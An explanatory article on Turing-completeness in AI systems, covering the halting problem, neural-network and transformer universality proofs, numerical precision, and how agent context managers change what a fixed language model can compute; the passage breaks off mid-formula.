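# Turing-Completeness in AI Systems: Termination, Unbounded Resource Use and the Cost of Bounding Computation

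## What it means for an AI system to be Turing-complete

A system is Turing-complete when, given enough time and memory, it can compute anything that a computer can. The term comes from the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that Alan Turing and others founded in the 1930s to determine what step-by-step procedures can do. Nearly every widely used programming language is Turing-complete, but a pocket calculator is not. This matters for AI safety because a system that can run any computation can also run one that never ends, and no general method can identify all such computations in advance. People who build planners, language models and agents (models that run in a loop with memory and tools) must therefore accept that possibility or restrict what their systems can do.

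### Turing machines and the universal machine

Turing-completeness is defined in terms of the Turing machine, an imaginary device with an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head scans one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A finite table of rules determines what the machine writes on the square, which way it moves, and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the scanned symbol. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled the device on a person calculating with pencil and paper, who can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and has a limited number of states of mind.

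A table of two rules is enough to make a Turing machine write 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever: in state 1, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2; in state 2, it writes 1, moves right and goes to state 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a machine with four working states that adds two numbers, representing each number n as a row of n + 1 ones. For 3 + 4, the tape starts with four 1s, a 0, and five 1s. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the 0 and overwrites it with a 1, goes back to the left end, erases one more 1 and halts. The eight 1s that remain represent 7. The same four states can add numbers of any size because the rules don't depend on the length of the rows.

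The definition is deliberately unrealistic. The tape never runs out and the number of steps is unlimited, so a lack of time or memory never makes a function uncomputable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some functions therefore count as computable even though calculating them might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. This lack of limits also makes negative results strong, because if a machine with unlimited tape and time cannot compute something, no computer that anyone builds will either.

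Mathematicians have also tried richer machines, with several tapes, two-dimensional tapes, or rules that allow more than one next move. These compute exactly the same functions as the plain machine. This equivalence is the main evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can. The thesis cannot be proved, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion, but nobody has found a counterexample.

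Turing then showed that one machine can simulate any other. To do this, he encoded each machine's rule table as a line of text. State 1 becomes DA and state 2 becomes DAA; a blank becomes D, the symbol 0 becomes DC, and the symbol 1 becomes DCC. The rule "in state 1 on a blank square, write 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. His universal machine starts with such a text on its tape and keeps a record of the other machine's tape and state further along. It repeatedly finds the rule that fits the latest record and writes out the resulting new record. The Python interpreter works on the same principle.

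In *Position*, a paper about language models, Cui, Wei and He (2026) call a collection of objects Turing-complete if, for every function that some Turing machine computes, the collection contains an object that computes it. The collection could be all the programs in a programming language, for example. A single system is Turing-complete if it is universal, meaning that for any computable function, some program can be put into the system's input to make it compute that function. In both cases, the system must accept inputs of any length. Cui and colleagues stress this condition because a Transformer, the network design behind current language models, takes in only a fixed number of tokens (short pieces of text) at each step.

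### Partial functions and semi-decidable questions

A function is total if it has an output for every input. Doubling a number, for example, is total. A partial function may have no output for some inputs, and a program that computes it never stops on those inputs.

It can be hard to tell whether a program computes a total or a partial function. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose a program takes a number n and searches upwards for the first pair of twin primes above n. Given 20, it returns 29 and 31 and stops. Whether there are infinitely many twin primes is an open question. If there are, the program computes a total function. If there is a last pair, the program runs forever on any n beyond it, and the function is partial. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) use a search of this sort to correct the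 common picture of endless computation as going round in circles. With no pair left to find, the program would keep testing larger numbers and never return to an earlier state.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. "Is n prime?" is decidable because one can divide n by every smaller number from 2 upwards and check whether any of them divides it exactly. A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run for ever when the answer is "no". "Does this program stop on this input?" is at least semi-decidable, since one can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it might stop later or it might never stop.

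The halting problem is the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. The following argument shows that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, even one that inspects the program's text for loops and reasons about the numbers in it instead of just watching the program run.

### Why no halting checker exists

Suppose H is a perfect halting checker. It takes the text of any program p and any input x. After a finite time, it outputs "halts" if p stops on x and "runs forever" if p does not.

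We can now write a new program, q, that contains H. It takes the text of a program p as input and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text. (A program can take its own text as input, just as a program that counts words can count the words in its own source code.) If H outputs "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", q stops at once.

Finally, suppose q runs on its own text. It first runs H to find out whether q halts on q. If H outputs "halts", q loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", q stops immediately. These are the only outputs H can give, and both are wrong. But we assumed that H was perfect, and everything else in q is trivial to write, so H cannot exist.

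The argument applies however H works inside. A neural network on a computer is a program, so training a better network will not produce a perfect checker. The result rules out only a checker that always answers "halts" or "runs forever" and is never wrong. A checker that may also output "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and on q it would output "don't know". For any one program and input, either the procedure that always outputs "halts" or the one that always outputs "runs forever" is right, but no single procedure is right for every program and input.

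Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find neither the halting problem nor the argument about q in it. Turing designed his machines to print the digits of a number forever, with no provision for stopping. He proved instead that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine will print digits forever, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The self-referential argument appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Christopher Strachey presented a version to working programmers in *The Computer Journal* in 1965. Several people disagreed with him there, according to the historian who writes as egdaylight.

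Turing's question about printing a given symbol is equivalent to the halting problem. We can alter any program so that it prints a chosen symbol, such as #, just before it stops and at no other time. The altered program then prints # if and only if the original halts. Deciding whether a system will ever produce a given output is therefore as hard in general as deciding whether it will stop. Rice's theorem extends this limit to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

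### The mapping a system offers

*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) lists Turing-completeness among the features of an AI system that could affect its safety. Whether a system has this feature depends on the mapping between inputs and outputs that it offers to its surroundings, not on the language it was written in. The paper's example is a very simple thermostat with software written in Java, a general-purpose language that is Turing-complete. The thermostat itself is not Turing-complete, because it only reads a temperature and turns the heating on or off, and no sequence of temperatures will make it do another computation, such as factorising a number.

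The system can become Turing-complete without a change of programming language. Suppose the manufacturer adds a box in which owners can type their own heating rules, with loops and as many stored values as they want. Given unlimited memory, an owner could then write any program in that box, and the mapping would be Turing-complete. A system that looks much simpler than Java can also be Turing-complete. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours.

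Hernández-Orallo and colleagues connect this to safety, starting with the difference between approximating a function and identifying it. A feedforward network, in which signals pass once through a fixed series of layers, is not Turing-complete because it has no loops or recursion (a procedure that calls itself), although many people say that neural networks can approximate any computable function. Such a network might learn to add every pair of numbers below a thousand and still be unable to add two forty-digit numbers, which would not even fit its inputs. The adding machine described earlier adds them correctly with a table of four states. The network does have the advantage that it always finishes, after the same number of layers whatever the input.

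With Turing-completeness, they continue, come the problems of termination, which they regard as an important hazard in some situations and a recurrent difficulty in software verification. They give no proof that the two go together, but there is a short one. Take any language in which every program is certain to stop, and suppose that one can list its programs for functions on whole numbers: p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Define a new function by

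d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1.

Anyone can compute d(n) by finding the nth program on the list, pₙ, running it on n, waiting for it to stop, and adding one to its output. But no program on the list computes d, because d differs from each pₙ on the input n. The language therefore cannot compute every computable function, so it is not Turing-complete. Any Turing-complete system must allow some runs that never end.

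Hernández-Orallo and colleagues are concerned that an AI planner, a system that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal, could enter an infinite loop while trying to solve a problem and use more and more resources as it ran. They present this as a possibility and report no actual case. Their description also combines two different failures. A program that loops in the strict sense returns to the same state with the same memory contents, so it wastes time and electricity, but its memory use cannot keep growing. A planner that needs ever more memory must keep reaching new states, as a search for twin primes does. A monitor that looks for repeated states will therefore detect a looping planner but miss one whose memory use keeps growing.

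One can respond by limiting the expressiveness of the language or by bounding the computation, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that this limits the tasks the system can undertake. A ban on endless programs also excludes some programs that always finish. The function d, for example, has a value for every input, yet the restricted language cannot express it. How much a practical system loses is a separate question, since few people have ever needed to compute d.

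They also remark that a system can start out Turing-complete and lose its universality after certain inputs or interactions, citing Barmpalias and Dowe (2012). For example, an interpreter that can compute any computable function, given the right input, would lose that ability after a command that locks it permanently into calculator mode. An evaluator's findings about what a system can compute on the day of its release may therefore no longer hold after later inputs.

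### Finite machines and the ladder of power

"Turing-complete or not" is a coarse test. It helps to have a ladder with three rungs, in order of memory.

The finite automaton, the weakest machine in the hierarchy, has a fixed number of states and no other memory. With two states it can track whether it has read an even or an odd number of 1s. It cannot check whether a row of 0s is as long as the row of 1s that follows if the rows can be any length. An automaton with ten states, for example, can read eleven different openings of zero to ten 0s, so at least two of them must leave it in the same state. If those two have four 0s and seven 0s, and four 1s come next, the automaton must give the same answer for both sequences, even though only the first has rows of equal length. Adding states can let an automaton handle longer rows, but the same argument applies to any fixed number of states.

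The middle level is a machine with memory linear in the input, meaning that its tape is a fixed multiple of the input's length. It can check the two rows by repeatedly crossing off one 0 and one 1 until one row runs out, using only the squares that held the input.

A Turing machine is the most powerful model in the standard hierarchy of automata. Its memory can grow larger than its input by any factor, which it needs to run arbitrary programs.

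*Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent in power to a finite automaton, which puts the model on its own at the bottom of the computational hierarchy. The model chooses its next token by looking at the last C tokens, and a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many sequences of C tokens, so each sequence can serve as one state. Conversely, a context of two tokens is enough to imitate any finite automaton, given a large enough vocabulary, because one token can hold the state and the other the latest input. The program around the model can make the whole system more powerful. Cui and colleagues show that, with the same kind of fixed model, the system has constant memory if the program summarises old text, has memory linear in the input if the program appends new text to a queue, and can be Turing-complete if the program does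 something more elaborate.

Strictly speaking, every physical computer is a finite-state machine. A computer with M bits of memory, counting the disk and everything else that can hold a value, has at most 2^M states. Suppose it runs deterministically and without outside input, so that each state fixes the next. If M = 3, it has at most eight states, so if it has not halted after eight steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. In general, such a computer will never halt if it has not done so after 2^M steps, so halting is decidable for these machines. This does not contradict the theorem about H, because a checker that uses this method has to simulate M bits and also count to 2^M, which takes more memory than the machines it checks have.

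Waiting for 2^M steps is useless as a general method for telling whether a program on a real computer will stop, because 2^M is too large. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory has 128 billion bits of it, and 2 to the power of 128 billion has more than 38 billion digits. A computer that had taken a billion steps every second since the Big Bang would by now have taken fewer than 10^27, enough to exhaust the states of a memory of only 88 bits, or eleven bytes. Some loops are short enough to show up early, and software that watches for repeated states can catch them. But the impracticality of the general method is one reason people still argue about what the finiteness of hardware means for verification.

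The argument also depends on the computer running in isolation. An agent that reads web pages and receives messages gets new input as it runs, so returning to an earlier state no longer guarantees that it will repeat the same steps. If it can rent more storage, M also increases.

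## Which neural networks are Turing-complete, and under what assumptions

A neural network computes with numbers instead of symbols on a tape. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The network can match a Turing machine only if it can repeat its calculation as often as the problem requires and store intermediate results even when they outnumber its neurons.

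A feedforward network can do neither. A network with 1,000 inputs followed by two layers of 1,000 neurons does two million multiplications on every input, however hard, and then stops. Training doesn't help, because it changes the weights but not the number of operations.

For any function on yes-or-no inputs of a fixed size, there is a feedforward network that computes it, even if the network has to store the whole table of answers. But this gives a separate network for each input size, while a Turing machine handles all sizes with one table of rules. Much of the argument about transformers depends on this difference.

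### A stack inside a single number

A recurrent network feeds its neurons' outputs back in as inputs at the next step, so the same neurons can run for any number of steps. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992, 1995) proved that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine, and that 886 neurons are enough to simulate a universal one.

The loop lets the network run for unlimited time. Because it has only 886 neurons, Siegelmann and Sontag get unlimited memory from the digits of the numbers that the neurons hold.

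They first replaced the tape with two stacks. A stack is a pile of symbols where a machine can only read the top symbol, remove it (pop) or add a new one above it (push). One stack holds everything to the left of the head, with the nearest symbol on top, and the other holds the scanned symbol and everything to its right. To move the head right, the machine pops a symbol from the right-hand stack and pushes it onto the left-hand one.

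Each stack of bits then becomes a fraction q, written in base 4, with the top of the stack first. The digit 1 stands for the bit 0, and the digit 3 stands for the bit 1. An empty stack is q = 0. If the stack holds 1, 0, 1 from top to bottom, then

q = 0.313 in base 4 = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

The neurons use a clipping function that turns any sum below 0 into 0 and any sum above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. The stack operations are:

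- read: top = clip(4q − 2)
- pop: new q = 4q − (2 × top + 1)
- push a bit b: new q = q/4 + (2b + 1)/4

With q = 55/64, reading gives 4 × 55/64 − 2 = 1.4375, which the neuron clips to 1, the correct top bit. Popping gives 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, which represents the stack 0, 1. A second read gives 4 × 7/16 − 2 = −0.25, which the neuron clips to 0, the correct next bit. Pushing a 0 onto the original stack instead gives 55/256 + 1/4 = 119/256, or 0.1313 in base 4. Neurons can perform all these operations because they require only multiplication by constants, addition and clipping.

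The digits 1 and 3 are used to leave a gap between the values of stacks with different top symbols. In ordinary binary, a stack with 1 on top and 0s below would be exactly 1/2, while one with 0 on top and a long run of 1s below would be just under 1/2. These values get arbitrarily close as the stacks get taller, so no neuron with fixed weights could always tell them apart. With digits 1 and 3, a stack with 0 on top is always below 1/2 and a stack with 1 on top is always at least 3/4.

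Each push divides the older contents by 4, which adds two binary digits to q, so a stack of k bits is a multiple of 1/4^k. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for any stack of 26 bits. A 27-bit stack with a 1 on top needs 54, so the computer rounds off part of the bottom symbol. If the simulated machine later returns to that symbol, it may read it wrongly. bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, has room for four bits.

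The 886-neuron network is a universal computer only if its arithmetic is exact, because it stores the unlimited tape in the digits of its neurons' values. If each neuron holds p bits, the network has at most 2^(886p) states, which makes it a very large finite automaton.

### Chain of thought as a tape

A transformer predicts the next token from the tokens before it. It has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention scores every earlier token, converts the scores into weights and combines information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. One pass through the layers is a feedforward calculation. When the model writes a chain of thought, it repeats this calculation for each new token and adds that token to the input for the next pass, so the growing text also serves as memory.

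*Attention Is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) proved that transformers can simulate Turing machines step by step. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) gave a construction for the design that current language models use. The model writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, and the token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.

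A transformer can only add to its chain of thought, whereas a Turing machine can overwrite its tape, so the transformer has to work out what is on the scanned square from the record of past steps. For example, the machine that adds 3 and 4 erases the leftmost 1 in step 1, reaches the 0 and turns back in step 5, and moves left over three 1s in steps 6 to 8. In step 9 it is back on the square it erased in step 1, so the transformer has to use the record of that step to determine that the square is blank.

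The eight tokens record four moves right and four left. Attention can average them, and the average is zero, so the head is back on its first square. Another attention layer then retrieves the machine's latest step on that square, step 1, and copies the symbol the machine left there, a blank. The original input has a 1 on that square, so a model that copied from the input would get the wrong symbol. The last part of the network looks up the rule for the current state and a blank, and the model writes the token for step 9.

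This method needs more precision as the computation gets longer. After a million steps, a head on its starting square gives an average of 0, and a head one square away gives 0.000001. Distinguishing them takes about twenty binary digits, and each doubling of the number of steps adds one more. That is far fewer digits than Siegelmann and Sontag's two for every bit in the stack, but the number is still not fixed.

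### Window length as memory

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that precision does not need to grow. For any Turing machine, a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision can simulate it on inputs of any length, given a long enough context window.

Their transformer imitates a Post machine, a finite automaton with a queue. At each step the Post machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. The queue can stand in for a Turing machine's tape if it holds the tape's contents in a circle. When the Turing machine's head moves right, the Post machine takes the old symbol off the front and puts the new one on the back. When the head moves left, the Post machine has to cycle through the whole queue.

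A sliding context window already works like the Post machine's queue, since a new token enters at one end and the oldest drops out at the other. Each token in the construction holds a tape symbol and a state. The positional encoding, which represents how far apart tokens are, gives the oldest token in the window the value 2, the newest 1 and all others 0. The model uses "hardmax" attention, which puts all its weight on the highest score, so it retrieves the symbol from the oldest token. The state comes from the newest token. A small feedforward network then applies the machine's rule to this symbol and state to produce the next token. The construction needs only one layer with one attention mechanism.

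If the Turing machine takes t steps and uses s squares, the transformer needs a window proportional to s and writes at most on the order of t × s tokens. A computation with a thousand squares and a million steps could take on the order of a billion tokens, with only about a thousand in the window at any time.

The converse also holds. A Turing machine can keep the latest s tokens on its tape, calculate the next one as the transformer would, and erase the oldest. Li and Wang therefore obtain an exact match,

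WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)], for any non-decreasing s(n) ≥ n.

Fixed-size transformers with a context window proportional to s(n) on inputs of length n solve the same yes-or-no problems as Turing machines that use a number of tape squares proportional to s(n). Earlier proofs needed a window that grew with the running time, which can be far larger than the number of squares. For example, a fifty-digit binary counter passes through more than 10^15 values but takes up only fifty squares.

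Applied to a universal machine, the theorem gives a single set of weights that can run any program written in the prompt. If the window can always grow, no algorithm can tell for every prompt whether the chain of thought will end. Li and Wang add that the transformer could run Levin's universal search, which tries all programs in parallel until one produces a solution that passes a check. The search never stops if the problem has no solution.

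### Rounded numbers and softmax attention

Hardmax is a simplification of softmax, which language models use. Softmax gives every token some weight, in proportion to e raised to the power of its score. If two scores differ by 0.001, softmax weights the tokens almost equally. Multiplying all scores by 10,000 makes the difference 10, which favours the higher-scoring token by about 22,000 to 1. This scaling can turn a hardmax construction into a softmax one, but in the earlier constructions the differences between scores shrink as the text gets longer, so the multiplier has to keep growing.

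Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid this by spreading each position over several coordinates instead of storing it as one precise number, as older proofs do. A position up to a million takes twenty binary digits, so they use twenty coordinates, each set to −1, 0 or 1. Rounding does not change these values, and the scores stay well apart. By their calculation, rounding to bfloat16 does not harm the construction until the context reaches about 10^38 tokens, whereas similar rounding can break earlier constructions at small context lengths, even with 32 bits.

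The model has to grow to handle longer computations. Its depth and width increase with the logarithm of the longest running time it has to handle, and its number of parameters with the cube of that logarithm. Going from a million steps to a billion multiplies the logarithm by 1.5 and the parameters by roughly 3.4. This growth is small, but whoever builds the model must first choose a limit on running time.

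Brösamle and Eckstein also tested which theory is more useful in practice. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard backtracking search, and models that wrote out one long chain of thought failed beyond a certain length. The older theory implies that more precision should help, while theirs implies that a larger model should. Larger models did better at long contexts, but going from 16 to 32 bits of precision made a negligible difference. The experiment covered only one task and small models, and they note that training won't necessarily find a computation that a transformer can represent.

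*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reportedly contains the only known proof that a softmax transformer with truly fixed parameters is Turing-complete. Its construction needs exponentially many tokens in the number of steps the simulated machine takes, and the precision it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### One model or a family of models

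Cui and colleagues object that most of these results are not about Turing-completeness at all. A company that deploys a language model fixes its weights, its precision and its maximum window. The proofs let at least one of these increase with the length of the input or of the chain of thought, and so, they argue, the proofs describe an endless family of models, with a larger member for each longer task. Their survey of the assumptions includes the following constructions, where n is the length of the input, t the number of tokens generated and s(n) the memory that the problem needs:

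| Construction | Context window | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | n + t | unbounded |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | n + t | grows as log(n + t) |
| Jiang and colleagues | n + t | unbounded |
| Li and Wang | s(n) | constant |

None of the constructions they place in this group has a constant window, and only two, Li and Wang's among them, have constant precision.

Cui and colleagues compare this with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so it handles inputs of only one length. John Savage proved in 1972 that if a Turing machine solves a yes-or-no problem in T(n) steps, then for each n there is a circuit that solves it for inputs of length n, using a number of gates at most proportional to T(n)². Despite this result, researchers don't consider a circuit Turing-complete.

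Circuit families can do things that no Turing machine can. If we number all programs and, for each n, choose a circuit with n input wires that always outputs 1 if program n halts on a blank tape and always outputs 0 if it doesn't, then the circuits together solve a version of the halting problem, even though each one is trivial. This is possible only because no algorithm has to choose the circuits, and none could choose correctly for every n. The transformer constructions don't have this problem, since they include explicit recipes for every size, but the example shows why a family with a member for every length differs from a universal machine.

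There are two possible answers to the objection against Li and Wang. First, they keep every parameter the same and change only the positional encoding, using an explicit formula, so that it marks the oldest token in a longer window. Second, they argue that the window has to grow because a model can't read all of an input longer than its window. This second argument assumes that the whole input must be in the window at once, which isn't necessary if a program (a context manager) feeds text to the model in portions.

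The first reply is stronger, but someone still has to set the window, and no algorithm can do this in advance for every computation on a universal machine. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for every program and input, a window long enough for the computation whenever the program halts. Halting is decidable for any isolated machine with a known, finite amount of memory, so this algorithm would let us solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The user of such a transformer can only try a window, and try a longer one if it is too short.

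Cui and colleagues treat the proofs as bounds on how much window, precision or depth is enough for a computation of a given size. If inputs never exceed a known length, a single member of the family can do the computation exactly. The proofs also show that the window and the arithmetic limit what a transformer can compute. Attention itself does not prevent a transformer from carrying out a step-by-step algorithm, and a longer window allows a longer computation.

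### What a single transformer cannot do

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, a preprint from September 2026, Qiao, Yu and colleagues study a single fixed transformer whose attention covers the entire text, however long. They say that a transformer "memorizes" a Turing machine if, on every input for which the machine halts, the answer at the end of the transformer's chain of thought is the machine's output. Under this definition, the transformer may do anything on inputs for which the machine runs forever.

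Qiao and colleagues call a machine non-converging if some input contains a block that can be repeated any number of times, with a different output for each number of repetitions. Arithmetic is an example, since 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on all have different values. They prove that no transformer with fixed finite precision memorizes a non-converging machine, and hence that no such transformer is Turing-complete.

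The proof relies on RoPE, a common positional encoding that represents the distance between two tokens by angles proportional to that distance. Suppose the model keeps two decimal places. A full circle is then 6.28, and an angle that grows by 1.00 per token returns to its starting value after exactly 157 tokens, or 25 turns, so attention can't distinguish distances that differ by 157. If the input is made very long by repeating "+1", either the weights of the additional tokens round to zero, or there are so many tokens that the sum in softmax exceeds the largest number the model can represent, and the rules of the proof then set all the weights to zero. Either way, adding another 157 copies of "+1" doesn't change any token the model writes. The model therefore gives the same answer to two sums with different values, so at least one answer is wrong.

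With this one angle and 32 layers, the proof guarantees such a collision only beyond about 50 million copies of "+1". A real model may make mistakes much earlier, for other reasons. The theorem also depends on the periodic encoding and the overflow rule, so it doesn't contradict Li and Wang, whose encoding isn't periodic and changes with the length of the window.

None of this guarantees that the transformer stops. Even a model that is far from Turing-complete can run forever, such as one that endlessly alternates between writing 0 and 1.

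For exact arithmetic, Qiao and colleagues start from a bound on sensitivity. Take an input of n tokens and change one of them, though not the last. In a transformer with L layers, the scores for the next token then change by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C is a constant that depends on the transformer but not on the input. In a fixed transformer the attention scores can't exceed some maximum, so no token among n can receive more than a certain multiple of 1/n of the weight. After one layer, the effect of the change is therefore at most proportional to 1/n. Each further layer can also collect the small effects on all the positions in between, and this adds a factor of ln n.

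With three layers and C set to 1, the bound is 0.048 for a thousand tokens and 0.00019 for a million. With 32 layers, it is useless at any realistic length, because it rises until n reaches e^31, about 29 trillion tokens, and doesn't drop below 1 until roughly 10^68. Qiao and colleagues prove that the bound is the best possible up to a constant factor by constructing a transformer that reaches it at every depth. That transformer just averages all earlier tokens in each layer, though. A trained model could be far less sensitive than the bound allows, or could stay sensitive at greater lengths than in the three-layer example.

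The bound matters for problems in which a small change to the input changes the answer. Qiao and colleagues call a Turing machine non-tame if it has infinitely many inputs whose output changes when at most a constant times n^α symbols are altered, where n is the input length and α is some number below 1. Machines that evaluate arithmetic expressions are non-tame, since replacing the last + in (((0+0)+0)+1) with × changes the value from 1 to 0. So are machines that decide whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s, a task that a finite automaton with two states can do. Qiao and colleagues prove that no fixed transformer memorizes a non-tame machine if, at every step, the score of the chosen token must beat all others by some fixed margin. As inputs that differ in so few symbols get longer, the transformer's scores for them become almost equal, and eventually it cannot choose different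 tokens by the required margin.

The margin is an essential condition. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token can, in exact arithmetic, decide by a difference of any size, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. For that case Qiao and colleagues have a theorem about models that come out of random training. They show that the probability of obtaining a transformer that memorizes a given machine is zero, under these conditions:

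- The machine is non-tame.
- Training yields a probability distribution over exact real-valued parameters that is absolutely continuous, meaning that any set of parameters with zero volume has zero probability.
- The number of different chains of thought that count as acceptable for an input of length n grows more slowly than √(n^(1−α)), with a correction for logarithms.

The proof fixes every parameter except the constants that the last layer adds to the token scores. Two long inputs with different answers produce nearly the same scores, so the model gets both right only if these constants lie in a very narrow range. The range shrinks toward nothing as inputs get longer, so the set of constants that work for inputs of every length has zero volume.

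Qiao and colleagues call their conditions reasonable, but the last two are open to question. Real training runs on computers with finite precision, so there are finitely many possible parameter settings and each can have a positive probability. They acknowledge that the theorem fails in this case, where the result about non-converging machines applies instead, under its own conditions. The limit on chains of thought is also strict. For n = 10,000 and α = 0 it is on the order of a hundred, before constants and logarithms, and a model that reasons in ordinary English has far more than a hundred ways to word a correct solution. The theorem therefore fits a model that must follow a set format much better than one that writes freely. A probability of zero also doesn't mean that no such transformer exists, because under a continuous distribution every exact parameter setting has probability zero.

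Qiao and colleagues consider it an open question whether a single transformer with exact arithmetic can be Turing-complete without any such conditions. They count the proof by Jiang and colleagues among those limited to inputs of bounded length, while Brösamle and Eckstein describe it as a result about one fixed set of parameters. The theorems about margins and random training don't settle the disagreement, because neither would apply to a hand-built transformer that picks its tokens by ever smaller differences.

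## How loops, memory and tools change what a fixed model can compute

A deployed language model runs inside a program that selects the model's input text, stores its output and either calls the model again or stops. The same model can be part of a system as weak as a finite automaton or as powerful as a Turing machine, depending on how the program stores text.

### One step of the cycle

Cui and colleagues describe a deployed system as three fixed parts, written (T, D, C):

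- T is the model. It takes the N tokens in its context window and gives every possible next token a probability.
- D is the decoding rule, which picks one token from those probabilities. The simplest rule always takes the most probable one.
- C is the context manager, which stores the text and selects the part that goes into the window.

If r is the stored text, each step has three stages:

window = C_w(r)
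new token = D(T(window))
new r = C_r(new token, r)

Suppose N is 4 and the stored text is "the cat sat on the". A simple manager puts the last four words, "cat sat on the", into the window. T gives "mat" a probability of 0.6 and "sofa" 0.1, D picks "mat", and C adds it to the stored text. The cycle repeats until C reaches a stopping condition, such as a special end token. The weights, the precision and N stay the same, and only r can grow.

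If C could be any program, it could do all the computing itself and the model would be irrelevant. Cui and colleagues therefore look mainly at simple managers, which keep text in a structure such as a queue and have a fixed amount of additional memory. These managers can only make small changes, such as removing a token from the front or adding one at the back.

### Compressing old text

Many products replace older text with a summary when the window fills. In the version that Cui and colleagues analyse, the model adds tokens until the stored text reaches N − 1 tokens. The manager then puts a "summarise" instruction in front of that text, and the model's summary replaces the text. If the input is longer than the window, the system works through it from left to right, compressing each portion together with the summary of everything before it.

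Cui and colleagues prove that such a system can compute no more than a finite automaton, however good its summaries are. A Turing machine can simulate it by reading the input once, from left to right. The machine needs to store only the current window and some working space for calculating the next token, neither of which grows with the input.

The system therefore cannot check whether two long strings are equal. Suppose the input is a string of bits, a # and a second string, and the manager compresses the first string and the # before the system reads the second. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a summary has at most 1,000, there are about 2^16,610 possible summaries. There are 2^17,000 strings of 17,000 bits, so two different strings, x and y, must produce the same summary. The system then gives the same answer for x#x and y#x, and one of those answers is wrong. If part of the first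 string is still in the window when the second begins, the same argument works with longer strings.

A summarising system can still do well on this task in practice. The summary could include a fingerprint of the first string, such as its remainder on division by a large prime, and the system could compare it with the fingerprint of the second. This would detect nearly all random pairs of unequal strings, but for long enough strings some unequal pairs will always have the same fingerprint.

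### A queue that cannot grow

A second kind of manager keeps the whole text in a queue that can be much longer than the window. At each step it gives the model the first N tokens, removes the first token and adds the model's new token to the end of the queue. In an ordinary chat, by contrast, the new token comes directly after the text the model has just read.

One token leaves and one arrives at each step, so an input of n tokens always occupies n places. A Turing machine can therefore simulate the system using memory linear in the input's length. Cui and colleagues also prove the converse, that such a system can do anything a linear-memory Turing machine can, even with a window of two tokens. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) had already shown that a table of rules giving one new token for each pair of tokens is enough.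 Cui and colleagues build a one-layer transformer for any such table. When the two tokens differ, one attention mechanism gives the first token 73% of the weight and another gives it 27%. From these two mixtures, a feedforward network with one neuron for each possible pair can determine both tokens and their order.

This system can check whether two strings are equal, as in 101#101. The queue acts as a ring. With a window of two tokens, the model can copy each token to the back of the queue and change it according to its right-hand neighbour. A marker attached to a token can therefore move one place left each time the window goes round the ring.

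The marker starts at the # and moves left past the beginning of the first string, which brings it round to the end of the second. It crosses off the last bit, a 1, and carries that value left past the # to the last bit of the first string. This is also a 1, so the marker crosses it off and goes round again for the next bit. If two bits differ, the model writes a "reject" token and the system stops. Once every bit in both strings is crossed off, the model writes "accept".

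The check takes fewer than 200 steps for these seven tokens. The same rules work for strings of any length, but two strings of a million bits would need about 4 × 10^18 steps, each a call to the model.

### Letting the queue grow

A queue of fixed length can't simulate every Turing machine, so Schuurmans and colleagues let the model append two tokens in some steps.

The construction uses Lag systems, which the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a finite table of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols of a string, finds the rule that matches them, appends the rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. When a Lag system simulates a Turing machine, its string holds the tape followed by an end marker, and the symbol at the head's position also records the machine's state. The system needs to append two symbols only when the head moves onto the end marker.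 It then replaces the marker with a blank square and a new marker, which makes the tape one square longer.

The simulation can be extremely slow. If the string has n symbols, moving the head one square to the left takes 2n steps, but moving it one square to the right takes

n(n − 1)² + 3n

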